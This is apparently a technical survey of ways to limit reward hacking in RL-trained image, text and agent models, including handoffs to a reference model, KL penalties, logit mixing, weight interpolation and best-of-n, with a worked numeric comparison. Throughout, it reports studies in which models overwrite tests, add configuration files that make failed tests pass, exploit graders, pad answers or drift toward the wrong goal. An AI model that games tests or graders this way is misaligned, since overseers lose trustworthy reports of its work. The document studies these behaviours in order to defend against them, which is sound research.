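Avoiding late steps doesn't fix a biased reward either. The full version of Direct-Align trains early steps and gives late ones less weight. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, annotators rated 5.9% of the resulting images excellent for realism, compared with 8.2% for the original FLUX. The rate rose to 38.9% only after Shen and colleagues also changed the reward. The new reward scored each image twice, once with a desired quality added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and used the difference so that biases affecting both scores equally would cancel out.

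### Which faults survive each handoff

Starting with the reference model clearly restores diversity. There is less evidence that it leaves texture damage in place, but the available results suggest it does. Training had given Jena and colleagues' models a cartoon-like look, which lowers CLIP scores when a prompt asks for a photo. On photo prompts, AIG scored slightly below LoRA scaling, which they attribute to AIG keeping more of the optimized model's style. LoRA scaling dilutes that style more because it also weakens the optimized model at late steps. Sorokin and colleagues warn that errors in the reward can still put artifacts into ImageReFL's images, although they found it more robust than ReFL.

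A reference-first handoff should remove some artifacts. A spot of light that covers much of the background is a coarse feature, so the early steps probably determine it. An artifact's size matters more here than whether people would call it "texture".

It is less clear whether color is set in early or late steps. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 rewards reddish tones and PickScore rewards purple ones, and they group color with the details that late steps refine. But a tint across a whole picture is a coarse feature, so by Beyler and Bach's account it should settle early. If it does, an optimized-first handoff might repair over-smooth skin without removing the tint.

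The closest thing to a test of whether late reference steps repair texture is an experiment with SGPO, the stage-based training method that Yan and colleagues compared with other RL methods. SGPO uses the preference reward only in the middle of denoising. In the early steps it rewards moving away from the initial noise, and in the late steps it rewards staying close to the pretrained model's output for the same prompt. With PickScore as the training reward, adding the late-step reward to the other two raised CLIP from 0.241 to 0.244, the aesthetic score from 5.765 to 5.808, and spectral entropy, a measure of the richness of detail, from 11.20 to 11.97.

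Keeping the late steps near the reference model therefore seems to help with detail without reducing quality. But SGPO does this during training, and the optimized model still generates every step. Because SGPO's target is a complete image, it constrains composition as well as texture.

Testing this directly would take few resources. An experimenter could use the same seeds to generate images with each model alone and with both orders of handoff, at several switch points, and have people rate diversity and texture separately. None of these papers did this. So far, the prediction about reference-first handoffs has moderate support, while the claim that an optimized-first handoff repairs texture rests mostly on reasoning about how diffusion works.

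### Choosing which steps to train

Developers can also apply the reward to only some steps during training and then generate with a single model. Barceló and colleagues did this with Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning (HRF), which adds noise to an image up to a chosen step and trains only on the steps that follow. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct kinds of image.

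| Training for aesthetic score | Aesthetic score (proxy) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5.11 | 10.34 |
| DDPO on all steps | 5.55 | 4.55 |
| HRF, fixed starting steps | 5.18 | 9.89 |
| HRF, adaptive starting steps | 5.41 | 9.59 |

With fixed starting steps, HRF kept nearly all the diversity but achieved only 16% of DDPO's gain in reward, so it may have preserved diversity only because it optimized less. The adaptive version is more impressive because it achieved 68% of the gain with almost the same diversity. A DDPO checkpoint with an aesthetic score near 5.41 would have made a fairer comparison.

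*Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did compare methods at the same proxy reward. Its method, AdaScope, trains only on the middle steps of image generation. It starts where the predicted image's match to the prompt stops fluctuating and ends where the reward levels off, on average from about step 5 to step 32. The researchers added AdaScope to four RL methods and trained each until it reached a set score on PickScore or the aesthetic model. Diversity was higher with AdaScope in all eight comparisons, and ImageReward was higher in seven. With DDPO and the aesthetic reward, training time fell from 12.3 hours to 5.2.

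AdaScope skips the early steps, while Shen and colleagues deliberately train them. They disagree partly because the RL methods' shared credit gives early steps a very noisy signal, while Direct-Align gets a separate gradient at each step. The two groups also looked for different faults, since the annotators in the Direct-Align experiment did not judge diversity.

Beyler and Bach keep every step in training but make early changes more expensive. In the simplest version, they add a second KL penalty that covers only the steps before a chosen time $s$:

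$$a\,\mathbb{E}[r] - D_{\text{KL}}(\text{all steps}) - w_0\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{steps before } s)$$

Here $a$ sets the strength of the reward. As $w_0$ grows, the early steps approach the reference model's, and the result approaches a reference-first handoff that needs only one set of weights. The motivating example is a reward for brighter handwritten digits. Eights are brighter on average, so an ordinary KL-penalized model produces more eights, which is unintended. The extra penalty keeps the mix of digits more balanced and lets the model brighten each one. The experiments cover only handwritten digits and mixtures of Gaussians, so the method's value for large image generators is unknown.

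The best steps to train also depend on the reward. In *Timestep Weighting*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small image generator on six rewards. Rewards for making the picture look like a car generally worked best with more emphasis on the noisy, early steps, while a reward for matching edge patterns worked best with less. For three rewards, moving the emphasis from noisy to cleaner steps during training beat every fixed weighting they tried. They measured how high the training reward could go, so these are the steps where a reward is easiest to raise, whether or not the images improve.

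This affects which model should go first in a handoff. When the reward concerns content, such as the number of objects, much of the useful learning probably affects early steps, and a reference-first handoff would discard it. In the GenEval experiment by He and colleagues, training without a penalty improved prompt-following but lowered a held-out preference score. If much of that drop came from texture, an optimized-first handoff might reverse it while keeping the correct objects, so this experiment would be a good setting for testing one.

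## Switching models partway through text and agent tasks

The results for image handoffs don't carry over directly to text, because text isn't generated in a fixed order from coarse to fine. An exploit can begin at any token, and an agent can work legitimately for hours before replacing the tests with a single command. No published experiment appears to have counted exploits when a reference model and an optimized model hand off text generation. The available evidence comes from studies of accuracy, preference scores and prefilled reasoning.

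### Order, switch point and number of switches

With an optimized-first handoff at token $k$, the probability of a whole answer is:

$$\pi_{\text{handoff}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{opt}}(y_{\leq k} \mid x)\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>k} \mid x, y_{\leq k})$$

The exploit rate is therefore how often the reference model goes on to complete an exploit, averaged over the optimized model's openings. The handoff lowers this rate to about the reference model's own if the reference model abandons exploits begun in the opening, but doesn't lower it at all if the reference model always completes them.

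A reference-first handoff looks like a poor defense against discrete exploits, because the optimized model can still start one at any point after the switch. It makes more sense as a defense against loss of diversity, since the opening of an answer often commits it to one approach.

The switch can happen after a fixed number of tokens or at an event, such as the end of the reasoning or the first command that touches a test file. The software can also switch many times, using either a fixed rule or a trained model that chooses which model generates next. With a single switch, only one model runs at a time, though the second must first process all the text so far. A rule that compares the two models' predictions requires running both at every token, as logit mixing does. As with weight averaging, a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint is usually easier to use as the reference model than a pretrained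 base.

### Preference training changes early tokens most

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested a handoff in which the optimized model starts the answer and the reference model finishes it. The optimized model was a Llama-3-8B model trained by several rounds of DPO, and the reference model was its supervised fine-tuned checkpoint. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was highest for the first tokens and fell as the answer went on.

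In one method, the optimized model wrote the first $t$ tokens and the reference model wrote the rest. In another, the optimized model wrote only the tokens where the KL divergence exceeded a threshold. Both methods got a higher reward at a given total KL divergence than mixing the two models' logits. The reward model came from the same project as the optimized model, so this was probably a gain in proxy reward and doesn't show that the answers were better.

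Their training experiments also suggest that much of the preference signal comes early in an answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a preference dataset with the answers cut short. When trained on the first half of each answer, the model had a length-adjusted win rate of 25.2%, compared with 24.9% for full answers and 21.5% before training. With only the first quarter, the gain disappeared.

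Qi and colleagues measured the falling divergence on text that began with the optimized model's choices. After such an opening, the reference model predicted nearly the same next tokens as the optimized model, so switching early loses little reward. But this also suggests that a flattering opening would usually lead to a flattering answer, whichever model finished it.

### Switching at the tokens where the models differ

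In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team switched models at individual tokens to find out which of RL's changes matter. The team compared the reference model, the pretrained base Qwen2.5-32B, with two RL-trained models, SimpleRL and DAPO. DAPO's training had no KL penalty and allowed larger changes than SimpleRL's.

They compared the models' predictions at each position using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence with a maximum of about 0.69 nats. On AIME 2024, it was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. As in the DPO experiment, the average divergence was highest at the start of an answer, with a smaller rise at the end.

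The team then let one model write by default and had the other choose the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. They capped the number of swaps per answer and raised the cap step by step, with 32 answers per problem. The table shows roughly how many swaps it took to recover or erase the gain from RL, not counting swaps where both models picked the same token.

| Test | Main writer | Tokens from the other model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
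|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | 3.9% from SimpleRL (38 tokens) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | 5.0% from base (29 tokens) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Base | 7.8% from DAPO (280 tokens) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | 10.1% from base (173 tokens) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 1.5% from SimpleRL (13 tokens) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | 4.7% from base (31 tokens) | 12.7% | under 4% |
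| AIME 2025 | Base | 6.5% from DAPO (230 tokens) | 5.0% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | 9.9% from base (181 tokens) | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the cap on swaps rose, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. The base model's substitutes mostly looked reasonable, but they still led the RL model to wrong solutions. RL had rarely introduced new choices at these positions, since the RL model's top choice was already among the base model's three most likely tokens more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO.

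This is a problem for any defense that has the reference model generate the tokens where the two models differ most. Those tokens contain much of what the optimized model learned in RL, so handing them back removes the competence along with any exploit, much as a heavy KL penalty did in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. Letting the optimized model generate those tokens instead would keep both.

*Sparse but Critical* did not measure hacking, and competition problems with known numerical answers offer few opportunities for it, so it's unclear how many divergent tokens a typical exploit needs. If exploits need fewer than honest solutions do, a partial handback could increase the share of successes that are exploits. Suppose an exploit depends on one choice that the reference model would almost never make, and an honest solution depends on three. Handing back each such choice with probability one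 half would leave 50% of the exploits but only about 13% of the honest solutions.

### Switch Generation

A switcher needs more information than the size of a difference to tell whether it is useful or harmful. In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose which model writes next. Their method, Switch Generation, uses three versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3: the pretrained base, the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, and the "aligned" model after preference training and RL.

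Every 50 tokens, the switcher reads the prompt and the answer so far, with labels showing which model wrote each part. It assigns each model a probability, and the software samples from the more probable models to choose which one writes next. The aligned model always writes the first and last segments.

To make a training example for the switcher, Feng and colleagues first generated part of an answer by switching among the three models at random. Each model then wrote one more segment. From each version, they generated 32 random continuations, scored the finished answers and averaged the scores. They labeled the model whose segment led to the highest average as the correct choice for that point. They made 10,000 examples per task.

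On 13 of 18 tasks, Switch Generation beat each model alone and eight other ways of combining them. The table gives accuracy on four tasks, with a separate switcher trained for each.

| Task | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Aligned | Random switching | Trained switcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 10.4% | 30.6% | 29.0% | 27.1% | 39.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 15.3% | 26.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 37.7% |
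| BigBench-Hard | 38.1% | 26.7% | 35.2% | 53.1% | 58.3% |
| GSM8K | 27.2% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 44.7% | 59.6% |

Training the switcher matters. On GSM8K, random switching scored 12 points below the aligned model alone, while the trained switcher scored about 3 points above it. Segment length also matters, since 100-token segments lowered GSM8K accuracy to 44.7%. Switching also restored diversity. On a test of how varied a model's movie reviews are, the aligned model scored 0.9, the pretrained base 13.8 and the trained switcher 17.4.

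The methods that combined logits did worst, averaging 19.0 across tasks compared with 29.9 for averaging weights. In the Zephyr experiment with DeRa, combining logits had done better than averaging weights. The logit methods may have done worse here because they included a pretrained base model that had never learned to answer questions. Running Switch Generation requires all three models and the switcher, but fine-tuning the aligned model on the combined answers kept 57.5% of the gain with a quarter of the compute.

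Feng and colleagues did not measure exploits. Like LAPO's safeguard, the switcher would need an estimate of the true reward to act as a defense. If the switcher learned from flawed tests, it would call the optimized model wherever that model was about to exploit them. The fixed first segment would also always give the optimized model a chance to begin an exploit.

### Whether the reference model continues an exploit

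The closest measurement of this comes from EleutherAI, an AI research group, which studied prefilled reasoning as a way to detect rare exploits. The group generated coding problems whose graders each had a known flaw, and hinted at the flaw in the prompts. It then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of some kinds of exploits and tested it on others. The first checkpoint, saved after one training step and almost identical to the original model, exploited the grader in about 0.03% of attempts.

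They also fine-tuned another copy of GPT-OSS-20b on exploits of the test problems to make a "donor". They took the donor's reasoning from attempts in which it had exploited the grader, gave the first words of that reasoning to the nearly untrained checkpoint, and let the checkpoint continue. For comparison, they used reasoning from a fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B, starting where it turned to the exploit, and reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request.

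| Source of the opening | 5 words | 10 words | 45 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor from the same model | 4.1% | 4.1% | 13.1% | 18.6% |
| Donor from a different model | 3.8% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Claude | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The donor from the same model wrote the most effective openings, and the checkpoint also assigned them the highest probability. This donor resembles the optimized model in an optimized-first handoff, so a reference model may be especially likely to continue text from its own optimized copy. Even after a 100-word opening, however, the checkpoint failed to produce a working exploit more than 80% of the time.

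The donor exploited the grader in about 34% of its own attempts. Together with the figures above, this gives a rough estimate of the exploit rate if the checkpoint took over every attempt after 100 words. The rate would be about 6% if only the openings from successful exploits had any effect, and about 19% if all openings were equally effective. The higher figure looks more plausible, because in a check on some of the problems, openings from successful exploits made the donor no more likely than usual to exploit. Both figures are well below the donor's 34%, but hundreds of times the checkpoint's own rate.

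There are good reasons not to rely on this estimate. The donor learned its exploits from examples instead of RL, the prompts contained hints, and the checkpoint took over during the reasoning, before any code was written. A reference model that takes over after half an exploit has been written might behave quite differently.

The same study suggests that suspicious words would be an unreliable trigger for a switch. A later checkpoint exploited the grader in 6.6% of attempts, and 17% of those exploits had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. When such words did appear, the first typically came about 41% of the way through. Among the 56 exploits from an earlier checkpoint, 62.5% had no such words, and EleutherAI's researchers thought these early exploits looked accidental.

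Finished exploits can also influence a second model. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-Coder-14B agent whose main hack was to add a configuration file that made failed tests count as passes. They gave other models three to ten of its passing submissions as references for a new task. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B without this training copied the hack in at most 0.6% of its submissions, GPT-5.5 in less than 1%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 51.5% to 84.9%.

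The result for the untouched Qwen model is encouraging but hard to interpret. A model can have a low rate because it fails to recognize or reproduce the hack, so a stronger reference model might copy it more often. The hacking agent had also trained on documents about the test environment before RL, so its true reference model would have known more about the hack than the untouched model did. And in a real handoff, the receiving model might not have to copy anything, because the configuration file would already be in place.

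### What an agent inherits

An agent that takes over a task inherits the files and other changes its predecessor made, and usually the full history of messages and commands. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that managed a simulated stock portfolio. The agents were instructed to maximize profit, but received messages in the simulation pressing them to lower emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted toward the wrong goal and the newer models did not. But when newer models took over GPT-4o-mini's run, several of them, including Qwen3-235B, also drifted toward the wrong goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments.

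In a variant where the goal changed partway through, most of the models recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly. But they often failed to sell the stocks they had inherited, even though the instructions covered the whole budget. A coding agent could fail in the same way by writing legitimate code after the switch but leaving an altered test file in place.

The receiving agent could also learn a new exploit from the history. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes agents that played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a hidden solution they could find. They often needed several games to discover it, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. The same model played every game, so this doesn't show that a reference model would pick up the exploit from reading another model's games.

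One precaution is to give the second model the files without the history. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They paired a weaker and a stronger model from the same company, tested switches at seven points in the first half of a typical run, and always kept the edited files. The table gives the share of issues solved. The single-model scores differ by switch direction because each row includes only tasks still unfinished at the switch.

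| Handoff | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Files and full history | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

An optimized-first handoff resembles the last two rows, since the model that takes over is usually the less capable one. In those rows, dropping the history lowered performance by about 5 points. A summary worked about as well as the full history, but one written by the optimized model could pass on the exploit. The models in these pairs differ by much more than RL on one reward, so the loss may be a different size in an optimized-first handoff.

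Dropping the history also leaves any altered tests on disk. A developer can restore the test files and configuration from a clean copy at the switch, which removes the exploits already known to be in those files. Discarding all the edits is safer, but it means starting again with the reference model.

### When an agent should switch

In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) tested the handoff most similar to one between a reference model and an optimized model. They switched between supervised fine-tuned checkpoints and their RL-trained versions partway through tasks, in both orders. They used two benchmarks, TravelPlanner, in which an agent gathers information and plans a trip, and ALFWorld, in which it does household tasks in a text-based simulation.

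In TravelPlanner, the second model took over just before the first model's final call and had up to four calls to finish. In ALFWorld, it took over when the task was exactly two actions from success and had two actions to finish. Attempts that never got that close counted as failures. The ALFWorld figures are for rooms the models had not seen in training.

| Task and model size | Reference model in both roles | Reference-first | Optimized-first | Optimized model in both roles |
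|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, 1.5B | 6.1% | 14.4% | 7.8% | 33.9% |
| TravelPlanner, 3B | 12.2% | 24.4% | 22.2% | 48.9% |
| TravelPlanner, 7B | 20.0% | 29.4% | 38.9% | 58.9% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 5.8% | 12.5% | 48.3% | 79.2% |

With the 7-billion-parameter models, the optimized-first order kept 49% of the gain from RL in TravelPlanner and 58% in ALFWorld, compared with 24% and 9% for the reference-first order. With the smallest model, the optimized-first order kept only 6%, apparently because the reference model could make little use of the information it received.

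The late switch favors whichever model goes first, especially in ALFWorld, where the optimized model got within two actions of success in 82.5% of attempts and the reference model in 13.3%. But handing even the last two actions to the reference model can lower the success rate considerably. When both models started from the same situations, the optimized model finished 95.7% of tasks and the reference model 56.5%.

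Agents may also be more likely to exploit some steps than others. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, exploit rates rose sharply when tasks grew from four steps to five. The first four steps were data processing that an agent could check for itself, while the fifth and sixth involved hidden data or recomputing the grader's result. This suggests switching to the reference model just before steps that involve the grader. But those steps may be the hardest to do honestly, and a weaker reference model could fail at them.

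Learning the switch point from data has not worked well so far. In *Handoff Curves*, Matos, Liu and Zhang (2026) collected 34,204 complete runs of three Qwen models, switching models once at many different steps and recording success and cost. They trained routers on these runs to predict which model should finish a task. In the main comparison, which started from a 35-billion-parameter model, allowing a later switch had no established benefit over choosing one model at the start. On a tool-use benchmark, it raised costs.

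The router was the weak point, because its predictions of how much a later switch would help had a correlation of only about 0.07 with the actual results. At one setting on the tool-use benchmark, its later switches to the smallest model led to success 44.4% of the time, compared with 77.0% if it had stayed with the original model. Better timing could still help, but any learned switch should have to beat the baseline of choosing one model per task.

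The missing experiment on exploits would take fairly few resources. It needs a reference model and a model optimized in an environment with a known loophole, such as the run_tests() problems that Wong and colleagues used. An experimenter could switch to the reference model before the optimized model mentions the loophole, after it has planned the exploit, or after it has written the replacement function. Counting exploits, failed attempts and honest solutions for each switch point would show how late the reference model can take over and still solve the problem honestly.

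## One exploit under each defense: a worked comparison

An invented example lets us compare every defense against the same exploit. A reference model is given a hard coding problem. In 99% of its answers it tries honestly, passes about three tests in ten and gets partial credit, for an expected proxy reward of 0.3. In the other 1% it overwrites the tests, which earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. All honest answers have the same expected reward, so training can only raise the proxy reward by exploiting more often. The example therefore ignores any useful skill that training might add and compares only how much of the exploit remains under each defense.

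### The KL penalty, mixing and selection

The exploit's reward is 0.7 higher than an honest answer's, so at the KL-penalized optimum the odds of the exploit are the reference model's odds, 1 to 99, multiplied by $\exp(0.7/\beta)$.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Odds of exploiting | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $e^{7}/99 = 11.08$ | 91.7% |
| 0.2 | $e^{3.5}/99 = 0.3345$ | 25.1% |
| 0.5 | $e^{1.4}/99 = 0.0410$ | 3.9% |

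The difficulty of the problem matters as much as $\beta$. If honest answers earned a reward of 0.8, the hacking rate at $\beta = 0.1$ would be only 6.9%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports a similar pattern in finished models, most of which hacked more often as puzzles got harder.

From here on, the optimized model is the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$. If we combine the optimized and reference models in an equal geometric mixture over the two strategies, the odds of the exploit are the square root of the product of the two models' odds, $\sqrt{11.08/99} = 0.3345$, which gives an exploit rate of 25.1%. Retraining at $\beta = 0.2$ gives the same result, as Liu and colleagues proved for whole outputs. Choosing one of the two models at random for each answer gives an exploit rate of $(91.7\% + 1\%)/2$, or 46.4%.

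Best-of-16 returns an exploit whenever at least one of the reference model's 16 candidates contains one, which happens $1 - 0.99^{16} = 14.9\%$ of the time. With best-of-64, the rate rises to 47.4%.

### Why weight interpolation has no formula

The log-odds of exploiting are −4.6 for the reference model and 2.4 for the optimized one. If they changed linearly with $\alpha$, the halfway model would have log-odds of −1.1 and exploit 25.1% of the time, like the mixture. But the halfway model's log-odds come from running the network with the averaged weights, so two pairs of models with the same exploit rates at both ends could have different rates halfway.

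*Rewarded soups* proves that, for nearby weights, the error in treating interpolation as mixing grows roughly with the square of the distance between them. Even a small error matters here, because if the halfway log-odds were off by as much as 1 in either direction, the exploit rate could be anywhere from 11% to 48%.

Evidence on the size of the error in practice is mixed. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the log-probabilities of tokens during RL and found they changed fairly linearly, with $R^2$ values mostly near 0.8, but those tokens came from the base model's own reasoning, which would seldom include a rare exploit. In image classifiers, *BUMP* (2026) found that interpolating the weights brought predictions only modestly closer to those from averaged logits. A developer therefore has to build the interpolated model and count its exploits.

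### Handoffs depend on when the choice happens

For a handoff, let $q$ be the share of choices between honesty and the exploit that happen before the switch. A later switch means a larger $q$. In the optimized-first order, suppose that the reference model continues 90% of the exploits already begun and finishes the rest honestly. The exploit rate is then:

$$q \times 0.917 \times 0.9 + (1-q) \times 0.01$$

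At $q = 0.8$ this is $0.660 + 0.002$, or 66.2%. At $q = 0.1$ it is $0.083 + 0.009$, or 9.2%.

In the reference-first order, suppose that early choices are binding, so the optimized model keeps to an honest approach once the reference model has begun one. The exploit rate is:

$$q \times 0.01 + (1-q) \times 0.917$$

This gives $0.008 + 0.183$, or 19.1%, at $q = 0.8$ and $0.001 + 0.825$, or 82.6%, at $q = 0.1$. Neither order is safer in general, because the defense requires the reference model to be running when the choice happens.

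In agent tasks, the choice to exploit often comes late. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, studied agent runs that contained reward hacking and found that the median first attempt came 60% of the way through and the median first success at 76%. If the first attempt marks the choice, a switch at 60% means $q = 0.5$, and the exploit rate is 41.8% for the optimized-first order and 46.4% for the reference-first order. But the agents started looking for weaknesses earlier, so some had probably settled on an exploit before they first tried it.

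The timing also seems to vary between models. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models on examples of reward hacking and trained classifiers to detect it from the models' internal activations. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's. This suggests the same switch point could have a different $q$ in each model, although a classifier's signal doesn't show exactly when a model commits to an exploit.

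The 90% continuation rate is a pessimistic guess, well above the under-20% rate in EleutherAI's experiment with 100-word openings. With a 20% rate, the optimized-first result at $q = 0.8$ would fall from 66.2% to 14.9%.

### An exploit the reference model already uses often

Suppose instead that the reference model exploits 30% of the time. Its odds are 3 to 7, so the optimized model's are $1{,}096.6 \times 3/7 = 470$, an exploit rate of 99.8%. The equal geometric mixture has odds of $\sqrt{470 \times 3/7} = 14.2$, or 93.4%, while random choice between the models gives 64.9%. Mixing was much better than random choice when the exploit was rare, but it is much worse here because neither model assigns the exploit a very low probability. Even returning completely to the reference model would leave an exploit rate of 30%.

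Training can amplify an exploit only slightly when enough honest answers earn the same reward. Suppose the reference model still exploits 1% of the time, but 30% of its honest answers earn the full reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing. The average honest reward is still 0.3, but training can now favor the honest answers that succeed. The KL-penalized optimum keeps the reference model's odds between answers with equal rewards, so the exploit rate can't exceed $0.01/(0.01 + 0.297) = 3.3\%$, however small $\beta$ is.

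Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found something close to this in real training. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 programming tasks with about three tests each. Before training, the model already wrote some wrong programs that passed these tests. Their share of the rewarded answers did not grow over 400 steps of RL, even without a KL penalty. On held-out tasks, the model ended only 0.2 points behind one trained with about 100 tests per task.

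*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows that real training can also depart from the formula in either direction. The paper reports training a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that also accepted one wrong answer to each. At the start, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. If each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because the other 63 problems penalized that answer. If all 64 accepted the same wrong answer, the average share rose to 16%, but individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs. An exploit that works on every problem, such as overwriting a shared test function, may therefore grow more than the formula predicts.

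How often the exploit appears before RL can also affect how often the model hacks afterward. Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share that were hacks. After RL, Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 19% of the time when 5% of the examples were hacks, and about half the time when 10% or 20% were.

### An exploit spread over many small choices

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists verbosity among the symptoms of reward hacking. Suppose an answer contains 100 places where the model could add padding. On average, the reference model pads 10 of them and the optimized model pads 50.

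The geometric mixture has padding odds of $\sqrt{1/9 \times 1} = 1/3$ at each place, so it pads 25 places. Choosing randomly between the models pads 30 places on average, but half of the answers come from the optimized model and have 50. If each model still padded at its own rate after a switch, an optimized-first handoff at $q = 0.8$ would pad $0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 10 = 42$ places, and a reference-first handoff would pad 18.

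A mistimed switch does less damage here, because no single choice decides the outcome. But the handoff figures are probably optimistic for the optimized-first order, because a model that continues a padded answer tends to match that answer's style. Mixing suits this case better, since it reduces padding throughout every answer.

### An exploit that shares its decisive tokens with real skill

Suppose solving the problem requires opening the test file to learn the expected output format. The reference model opens it 2% of the time and the optimized model 90%. Once the file is open, both models solve the problem honestly 80% of the time and overwrite the tests 20% of the time. The optimized model therefore produces an honest solution in 72% of attempts and an exploit in 18%.

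An equal mixture opens the file with odds of $\sqrt{(2/98) \times 9} = 0.429$, or 30% of the time. This cuts exploits to 6% and honest solutions to 24% without changing their ratio. Handing the decision to open the file back to the reference model also reduces both without changing their ratio. The token swaps in *Sparse but Critical* similarly erased what RL had taught.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe a related problem during training. An update that favors correct answers over rejected ones can also favor exploits over correct answers, so learning the task increases the exploit's share of the rewarded answers. They also prove that no correction based only on the grader's feedback is guaranteed to reduce exploits without reducing correct answers. Swapping the labels "correct" and "exploit" among the accepted answers would leave the training record unchanged,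 so any update that reduces exploits under one labeling reduces correct answers under the other.

Their proof covers regularization, including a KL penalty. The same argument should apply to mixing and handoffs, which don't use correctness labels either. These methods can still help if the reference model prefers correct answers, but that is an assumption. Moya and colleagues avoided this limit by checking some accepted answers for correctness and using the resulting labels to correct the training. In a language model, this reduced exploits and raised correctness.

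### The methods compared

The table applies each method to all four cases. Figures in parentheses assume that interpolation changes the log-odds linearly. The best-of-16 figures assume that more padding always earns more reward and that any answer that opens the file scores higher than one that doesn't. In the last column, $q$ is the share of decisions about opening the file that are made before the switch.

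| Method | Rare exploit | Common exploit | Padded places out of 100 | Shared tokens: exploits / honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 30% | 10 | 0.4% / 1.6% |
| Optimized model | 91.7% | 99.8% | 50 | 18% / 72% |
| Retraining with twice the KL penalty | 25.1% | 93.4% | 25 | 6% / 24% |
| Equal geometric mixture | 25.1% | 93.4% | 25 | 6% / 24% |
| Weight interpolation, $\alpha = 0.5$ | (25.1%) | (93.4%) | (25) | (6% / 24%) |
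| Random choice of model | 46.4% | 64.9% | 30 | 9.2% / 36.8% |
| Best-of-16 | 14.9% | 99.7% | about 15 | 5.5% / 22.1% |
| Optimized-first, $q = 0.1$ | 9.2% | 36.0% | 14 | 2.2% / 8.6% |
| Optimized-first, $q = 0.8$ | 66.2% | 77.8% | 42 | 14.5% / 57.9% |
| Reference-first, $q = 0.1$ | 82.6% | 92.8% | 46 | 16.2% / 65.0% |
| Reference-first, $q = 0.8$ | 19.1% | 44.0% | 18 | 3.9% / 15.7% |

### Telling the cases apart

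Sampling from the reference model shows whether the exploit is already common. About 300 answers give a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs 1% of the time. Zhang sampled 16 answers per task before training and counted the wrong programs that passed the original tests. Across tasks, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the reward that later went to wrong programs.

The count should include failed attempts. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a model that often tried to rewrite its tests from the first step of RL, but usually failed because its own solutions couldn't pass the new tests. Counting only successful exploits would have made this behavior look rare. The count also doesn't predict how soon hacking will become common. In coding experiments in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach a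 hacking rate of 50%.

A developer can test whether the exploit depends on one choice or many by cutting the optimized model's answers at successive points and generating many continuations from each. A sudden jump in the exploit rate indicates a discrete choice and shows where it happens. *Thought Branches* (2025) used 100 continuations per sentence to study decisions to commit blackmail, and *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) offers statistical tests for abrupt changes in the likely outcome. Padding is easier to study by counting words, bullet points and similar features in both models' answers, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) does for models before and after RL.

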